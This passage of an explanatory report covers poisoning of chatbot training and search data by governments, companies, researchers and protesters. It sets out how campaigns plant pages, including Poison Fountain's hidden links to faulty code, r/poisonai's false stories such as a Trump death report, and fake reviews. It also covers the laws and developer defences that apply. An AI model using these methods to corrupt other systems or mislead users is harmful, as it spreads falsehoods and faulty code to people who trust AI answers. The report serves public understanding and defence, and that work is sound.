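The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam and Denmark. It compared models' answers to 4,941 questions about these countries' governments, asked in the local language and in English. Where press freedom was low, the answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language. Where it was high, the answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical.

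This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. For example, people there may write more cautiously about their government even on private websites. A small weakness is that a model from OpenAI judged OpenAI's answers and one from Anthropic judged Anthropic's, while the human check covered only China. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the Chinese findings are limited to one country or language.

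Most of these models are now old. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues repeat the memorisation test, the Chinese-English comparison and the 37-country audit on models that were current at publication, and they report that the results held. The site's written summary gives only the original percentages, so readers can't tell from it whether the effect has grown or shrunk.

### Why influence does not prove intent

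Waight and colleagues call the mechanism similar to data poisoning but add that it "does not necessarily require intent". They believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. Chinese officials script newspaper articles to influence readers, so the articles are propaganda in the training corpus rather than data poisoning, even though they change a model's answers.

In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, the researchers found signs that public health agencies also shape models' answers, especially in languages spoken mainly in one country. Nobody would call this poisoning, since the agencies are only publishing information such as the dates for measles vaccinations.

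The dataset of state media from 136 countries shows that a government's share of the training data can rise even if the government does nothing. Li and colleagues divided the outlets into independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose content the state controls. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise happened because independent outlets blocked crawlers. The number of pages from those outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less.

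The 93% figure is a share of state media pages, which made up only 0.19% of all English pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013. It also depends on how the researchers classify outlets. They applied the 2025 labels to every year, and with the 2022 labels the share rises from 33% to 82%.

State media supplied a much larger share of the pages in some smaller languages. They supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, mostly from controlled outlets. But they also supplied 6.8% of Māori pages and 7.7% of pages in Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, all from independent broadcasters. A large share may simply mean that few others publish in the language.

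A government's news sites could double their share of a training corpus because other publishers had left it. If the government had simply kept its sites unchanged and free to read, this would not suggest that it wanted to poison a model.

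## What restrains researchers, protesters, companies and governments

Campaigners can rarely choose an easy subject, and some laws that apply to campaigns hardly affect researchers. Warnings about chatbot manipulation often compare demonstrations with campaigns without accounting for these differences. The argument is that if one person can get a joke into chatbots' answers while trying not to hurt anybody, a company or government that wants people to believe a falsehood should manage much more. This comparison is sound as far as motives go.

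### Four kinds of actor compared

The table shows typical conduct. Individual cases can be better or worse.

| | Researchers | Protesters | Companies | Governments and their contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Expose a weakness | Make models less useful, or deter copying | Sell something | Win support for a policy |
| Choice of claim | Harmless and easy to trace | Absurd stories, faulty code or altered images | Flattering and plausible | Plausible, often selective rather than false |
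| Scale | A handful of texts in most live tests | A forum with tens of thousands of members | 13 posts in one $14 purchase, thousands a day in support-number fraud | 124 reports in nine days for Hanover, millions of articles a year for the pro-Russian Pravda network |
| Duration | Weeks for the BBC test, two years for bixonimania | No end date | As long as it pays | Months under a contract, or years |
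| Disclosure | After the test | The aim is public, but a copied post may carry no warning | Often none | A notice on the page where US law requires one |
| Clean-up | Expected, but often incomplete | None known | Rarely voluntary | None known |
| Money | Salary or grant | Little or none | Sales, or a vendor's fees | State budgets, such as $46.5 million for Clock Tower X's whole campaign |
| Penalty | Formal warning, retraction or a ban from a community | Loss of an account, with an unclear risk of prosecution | Fines and lawsuits | Bad publicity, or prosecution of an agent who hides the client |

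Planted content works better if it is plausible, plentiful, long-lasting and hard to trace. Careful researchers give up all of these advantages. The bixonimania preprints, for example, thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy, whereas a fraudster who plants a fake airline phone number wants it to look real. Once researchers have a result, they also have a reason to stop and reveal the trick, since others can learn from the demonstration only if it is made public. A company has less reason to do either, because it may lose its place in AI answers if it stops publishing and its customers' trust if it reveals its role.

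Researchers have a large advantage because they can pick a subject nobody else has written about. A single false answer may be enough for their purpose. A company needs its product to appear in answers to customers' ordinary questions often enough to repay the cost, and its competitors may be paying to do the same.

### From a small demonstration to a large campaign

Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing the article about hot dogs, according to the passage Schneier quotes in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Despite that title, Germain's test concerned search, not training.

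It showed that the chatbots had no reliable check against a claim with a single, self-interested source. A more plausible claim would probably pass too, because it would look less odd. The same reasoning applies to bixonimania. Chatbots accepted the fake research despite the jokes in the text, so they would very likely have accepted a fake paper without jokes.

The inference is much weaker when a claim competes with other pages. Nobody else had ranked technology journalists by hot dog eating, but someone promoting a blood-pressure monitor competes with manufacturers, pharmacies, reviewers and other vendors' planted posts. An absurd claim is easier to reject than a serious one, but fewer pages contradict it, and a demonstration cannot separate these two effects.

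Success also does not grow in proportion to the number of pages. If little else has been written about a subject, one page may already produce the false answer most of the time, so a thousand more would add little. A thousand pages may change nothing when a subject is already well covered. Alyukov's team found that chatbots cited the Pravda network only where reliable coverage was scarce, despite the network's enormous output. This counts against the idea that volume alone is enough, although a network that copies everything is a poor guide to what a focused campaign could do.

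Published demonstrations are also a biased sample, because a journalist whose trick failed would have nothing to publish. Germain's test supports the conclusion that a serious effort could do more damage on a similarly neglected subject, but it gives no basis for estimating how much more.

### Foreign-agent registration in the United States

Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), agents must register, file copies of what they distribute and label it. FARA doesn't require the material to be true or balanced, or limit how much of it an agent may publish.

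The label is easy to miss. On a page from Allyvia, one of the Clock Tower X sites, it comes after the menu, the contact links and the copyright line. FARA was designed for readers who see the page itself, not a chatbot's summary of it.

Registration has not ended criticism of the work. Craig Holman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner that he had never heard of another lobbying interest manipulating search results. Parscale denied running a "foreign influence campaign" and said the work corrected false claims by Iran. FARA requires the same disclosure whichever of them is right.

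Agents who hide their clients face a more serious risk, though it has fallen. On her first day in office in February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal FARA charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage. Within days, the law firm King & Spalding warned in *Trump’s DOJ Rolls Back Enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2025) that a literal reading might exclude operations that put information into the country instead of taking it out. Such a reading would exclude nearly every campaign aimed at chatbots.

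In practice, prosecutors continued most of the cases already under way. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026), another law firm's review, reports that the musician Pras Michel was sentenced to 14 years in November 2025 for his part in an unregistered lobbying campaign. The case closest to planted content is against Sue Terry, a former CIA analyst. Prosecutors allege that she advocated policies in articles and media appearances at the direction of a South Korean intelligence officer. She objected that they had singled her out over work for a close ally, and they replied that FARA covers any undisclosed client, not only adversaries.

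These cases show that FARA still has force, but they are weak evidence of how it will be enforced in future because investigators opened them under earlier policies. Bondi also disbanded the FBI task force that had supplied many foreign-influence investigations. Civil enforcement remains possible. None of the cases Mayer Brown describes concerned chatbots.

A contractor can't avoid registration by sticking to harmless subjects. In October 2024 the Justice Department advised the US subsidiary of a foreign state media company to register, although the subsidiary had promised only non-political cultural and educational programmes. Five states, including Texas, have passed their own versions of FARA, but these laws typically target China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries, so they would not usually cover work for Israel.

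Foreign operators without an American contractor are beyond FARA's practical reach. Their work raises questions of international law that military lawyers are still debating. *Poisoned Wells Before The War* (2026), published on Articles of War, a site run by a West Point research institute, predicts that data poisoning may become central to military operations that use AI. It also mentions an earlier article on the domestic legal authority for American poisoning operations. The earlier article's existence suggests that lawyers think the United States might poison data, but is not evidence that it has done so.

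### Consumer-protection and fraud law

A US Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in October 2024 prohibits businesses from writing or buying reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. It also prohibits a company from setting up a review site that looks independent but covers the company's own products. The rule applies to some of the most common material in commercial campaigns, even though regulators wrote it with human readers in mind.

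The penalties for fake reviews can far exceed the cost of posting them. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026) gives a maximum of $53,088 per violation. If a court treated each review as a separate violation, 100 fake reviews could cost a company more than $5 million.

Enforcement began slowly. The FTC sent warning letters to ten companies in December 2025, without formally finding that any of them had broken the rule. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) describes the first two cases, both from spring 2026:

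- The FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly helped children grow taller. It alleged that employees had posted fake reviews and that the company had used fake social media profiles to praise itself.
- The Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly advertised invented local repair businesses and gave them five-star reviews.

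The second case resembles Dark Sourcery, since both involve contact details that lead customers to the wrong business, but in the second case the authorities knew whom to sue. Fraud is already illegal almost everywhere, so the fraudsters behind the false airline numbers are protected mainly by anonymity and distance.

Neither case concerned chatbots, and consumer law covers sales, so it would not apply to political reports like Hanover's. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy that directly mentions AI. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), it concerns AI companies that manipulate their own systems in ways consumers would not reasonably expect. It is aimed at developers that secretly favour certain answers, not at outsiders who plant pages.

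### Chinese rules

Chinese regulators can act against a false ranking without proving that a chatbot repeated it. Chen and Zhu explain that false commercial promotion is unlawful once it meets the legal definition, whether or not an AI system cited it or a customer believed it. If a chatbot recommends the product in one test but not the next, that may affect the size of the penalty, but not whether the company broke the law. Regulators therefore don't have to connect a planted page to a chatbot's answer, which is the hardest part of an audit.

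Accusing a company of using technical means to disrupt a chatbot requires more evidence. Chen and Zhu point out that a chatbot can cite false information without anyone having disrupted it in the legal sense. To support such an accusation, they recommend repeated tests over time, records of unusual citations and logs of what the company published.

They would also divide responsibility along the supply chain. A client who orders invented rankings, or knowingly allows them, should normally carry most of the blame. A vendor that makes up figures unprompted can also be liable. The chatbot's developer is neither automatically responsible for everything the chatbot cites nor automatically excused. They want an offender to remove its own posts and ask other platforms to correct or delete copies. Reviewers expect a similar clean-up from researchers, but this one is so far only a proposal.

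The Shenzhen fine of 50,000 yuan, about $7,300, is an example of the law being enforced. DoNews' *深圳一GEO服务商因编造虚假排名被罚5万元* (2026), an automatically generated news brief, cites the Anti-Unfair Competition Law and a set of rules on online competition as the basis for the fine, and mentions an earlier case in Beijing's Chaoyang district. A fine of this size would hurt a small vendor, but a larger vendor could treat it as a business expense.

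Criminal law may apply when a campaign attacks someone. *AI投毒产业链揭秘* (2026), a self-published post on the Chinese portal Sina, mentions a Shanghai police case over AI-generated smears against a carmaker. It also lists the price of Liqing, the program used to promote the invented wristband, as only 39.9 yuan. Both details need confirmation from a stronger source.

China also has voluntary standards for GEO. They cover how vendors measure a client's visibility, what contracts should contain, how to set prices and what counts as manipulation, according to *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026). Clients can use them to choose a vendor or write a contract, but a vendor that sells fake reviews has little reason to adopt them.

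### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires appropriate measures to prevent and detect data poisoning, as noted in *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026), a Stuff essay by three academics at Monash University in Australia. This duty applies to developers, who are usually the targets of poisoning, and does not make it an offence to plant a poisoned web page.

The duty in Article 15 applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, and these do not normally include general-purpose chatbots. Its wording on data poisoning also does not cover false pages that a chatbot finds by searching. Other European laws on advertising and fraud may still apply to whoever published the page.

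### Platforms, journalists and competing pages

Platforms can act faster than courts, but their decisions vary. Reddit's chief legal officer called the University of Zurich study "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*), but the company left r/poisonai, the forum behind the false report of Donald Trump's death, online as satire. The distinction is reasonable for Reddit's users, because the Zurich accounts deceived people in conversation, while anyone who visits r/poisonai can see that its posts are jokes.

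Reddit told AdNews that recent improvements had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments. The number it missed is unknown. Volunteers do much of the remaining work, and 404 Media questions whether they can keep up when a poisoning attempt may need only a few words in one comment. Bans also hurt identifiable people most, because a marketing company can often open a new account, which the University of Minnesota could not simply do after Linux maintainers blocked it.

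Journalists have exposed most of the known campaigns, with mixed results. CCTV's programme preceded the Shenzhen fine and the voluntary standards, but neither that programme nor the press reports on Hanover immediately stopped the work they exposed. Exposure harms a registered campaign less than a secret one, because the registered campaign never officially hid its sponsor.

Reporting on a campaign creates accurate pages that chatbots can find when they search, but it may come too late to help with training. Anika Collier Navaroli warns in Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) that planted information loses its source once a model has learned it, which is a good reason to report a campaign early.

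Only competition from accurate pages limits everyone, including anonymous operators abroad. It may partly explain why the Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any Clock Tower X site, although other reporters had more success. The newspaper does not say how many prompts it tried, so this is weak evidence that the campaign failed. Anthropic told the newspaper that Claude's search results vary because they come through third-party infrastructure, and that the company reviews cases where low-quality sources appear and tries to make them less likely. Developers can therefore limit a campaign without a legal ruling, but outsiders cannot see how consistently they do so.

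### Protest poisoning

Protesters are the hardest to judge. Like researchers, they often announce what they are doing, and many earn nothing from it, but they also want the effect to last and don't plan to clean up, as is true of people who run malicious campaigns.

#### Artists and website owners

The idea of using data as leverage predates ChatGPT. MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021) describes a proposal by Northwestern University researchers that the public use its collective data to bargain with technology companies, because the companies' algorithms are worthless without it.

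In 2023 researchers at the University of Chicago developed two tools for artists. Glaze makes an artist's style harder for a model to imitate. Nightshade alters an image so that a model trained on it learns the wrong associations, while people see almost the same picture. Both address the complaint that AI companies copy artists' work without permission and then sell a product that competes with them.

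Police use the same idea. The Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* describes a tool called Silverer, which alters images to make it harder for criminals to produce deepfakes and child abuse material from them. Few people would object to someone protecting family photographs this way.

A similar tool for text is ShieldFont, a typeface that gives crawlers nonsense in place of a page's real content (TechSpot, *This free font can trick AI scrapers into swallowing gibberish*, 2026). Website owners also complain about the cost of crawling. In *Webmaster! It's time to serve slop to AI crawlers* (iczelia, 2026), one operator reports that bots from Meta and Anthropic sent waves of pointless requests in a single week, and that most bots ignore robots.txt.

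These tools mainly affect someone who copies the protected work. The owner has clearly refused permission, and a developer can avoid the damage by leaving the work alone. The tools are therefore much easier to justify than material created only to damage a model.

#### Poison Fountain and r/poisonai

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, belongs to the more aggressive kind. It asks website owners to add hidden links to faulty computer code so that AI companies' crawlers will collect it. In a statement quoted in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), the group calls machine intelligence "a threat to the human species" and says it wants to damage such systems. An unnamed member told The Register that the participants work for major US AI companies. The member argued that "what's left is weapons" because regulation can't stop a technology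 that has already spread worldwide.

The Reddit forum r/poisonai also started that January and had about 46,000 followers by August. Its members post jokes claiming, for example, that blue whales are orange or that Vice President JD Vance died of rabies. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* describes the forum's purpose as showing how readily AI models present falsehoods as fact. That purpose is close to a researcher's, but the forum has no end date and nobody responsible for checking where the jokes spread.

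#### The civil disobedience argument

The Monash academics make the most developed case for protest poisoning. They compare it with Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat and with workers' destruction of machinery during labour disputes. If governments allow AI companies to violate people's rights to privacy, copyright or secure work, they argue, poisoning may be justified even where it is illegal. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who described civil disobedience as a stabilising device in a constitutional system.

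The comparison with Parks fits poorly. She broke an unjust rule openly and accepted arrest, and Rawls also had in mind public acts by people willing to face the legal consequences. Poison Fountain's insiders are anonymous, and hidden links work only if crawlers fail to recognise them. Machine breaking is a closer comparison, but it is harder to defend as an appeal to the public's sense of justice. An artist who says openly that her images contain Nightshade is closer to Rawls's idea than Poison Fountain or r/poisonai.

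It is unclear whether protesters are breaking the law. The Monash academics say that protesters could face criminal penalties under American and British computer-misuse laws, and are probably breaching AI companies' terms of service. Prosecuting someone who publishes false text on her own website would be difficult because she has not broken into anybody's computer. Someone who knowingly supplies code designed to cause damage may have a weaker defence.

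#### Harm to ordinary users

The main objection to data poisoning is that it harms the wrong people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage, and the Monash academics accept that this is a significant problem because users trust AI systems too much. For example, if a programmer puts a poisoned model's faulty code into a hospital's booking system, it could harm people who never chose to use AI.

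Logic errors in code are hard to notice, so poisoning that occasionally produces them could hurt some users without making anyone give up AI. Supporters could fairly argue that obvious failures would teach people to be sceptical and push companies to change. A visibly broken model would also be safer than one with subtle errors, but it is more likely to fail its developer's tests before release.

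#### Does it work?

There is little evidence that protest poisoning has damaged a commercial model. Landymore notes that it is unclear how many sites will join Poison Fountain and whether companies can filter out its code. The project's publicity makes filtering easier, since developers can collect the same code and train a filter on it.

The 250-document result that the Monash academics cite comes from an experiment that planted a backdoor, whereas Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, which depends on the poisoned share of the data. Even a billion tokens of bad code would be less than 0.01% of a corpus the size of English FineWeb. They would be a larger share of the code in that corpus, so some effect on models' programming ability is possible.

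Developers also have defences. *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* (2025) cites a report by Laxmi Korada of Microsoft, who found that all the leading AI companies had developed countermeasures, though he still considered poisoning a serious threat. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, suggests a check that should detect general damage, in which developers test a model's accuracy on a small, carefully labelled dataset that they never use for training.

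*AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) describes research which found that people can fairly easily bypass the tools artists use to protect their images, for instance by using software to enlarge or shrink the image. An artist has to choose one protection before publishing, while someone copying the image can try several ways around it later. Wilkowski warns that the tools may give artists a false sense of security. They may still discourage casual copying, and an artist loses little by using one if she doesn't rely on it.

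The protesters' best-documented success is the false report of Donald Trump's death in DuckDuckGo's AI summary. The post gave the date of death as 7 June 2026, and Dellinger's *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (2026) reported the summary on 25 June. That is too soon for training to be the cause, so this was retrieval poisoning. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, leaves open whether training or input data was responsible. In August, AdNews found that the answer appeared to have been corrected.

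The protesters showed that an AI summary could repeat an obvious joke, but they did not damage a model. They mainly embarrassed DuckDuckGo, a small search company that uses models from other companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. DuckDuckGo had already been attracting users by promoting a search page without AI.
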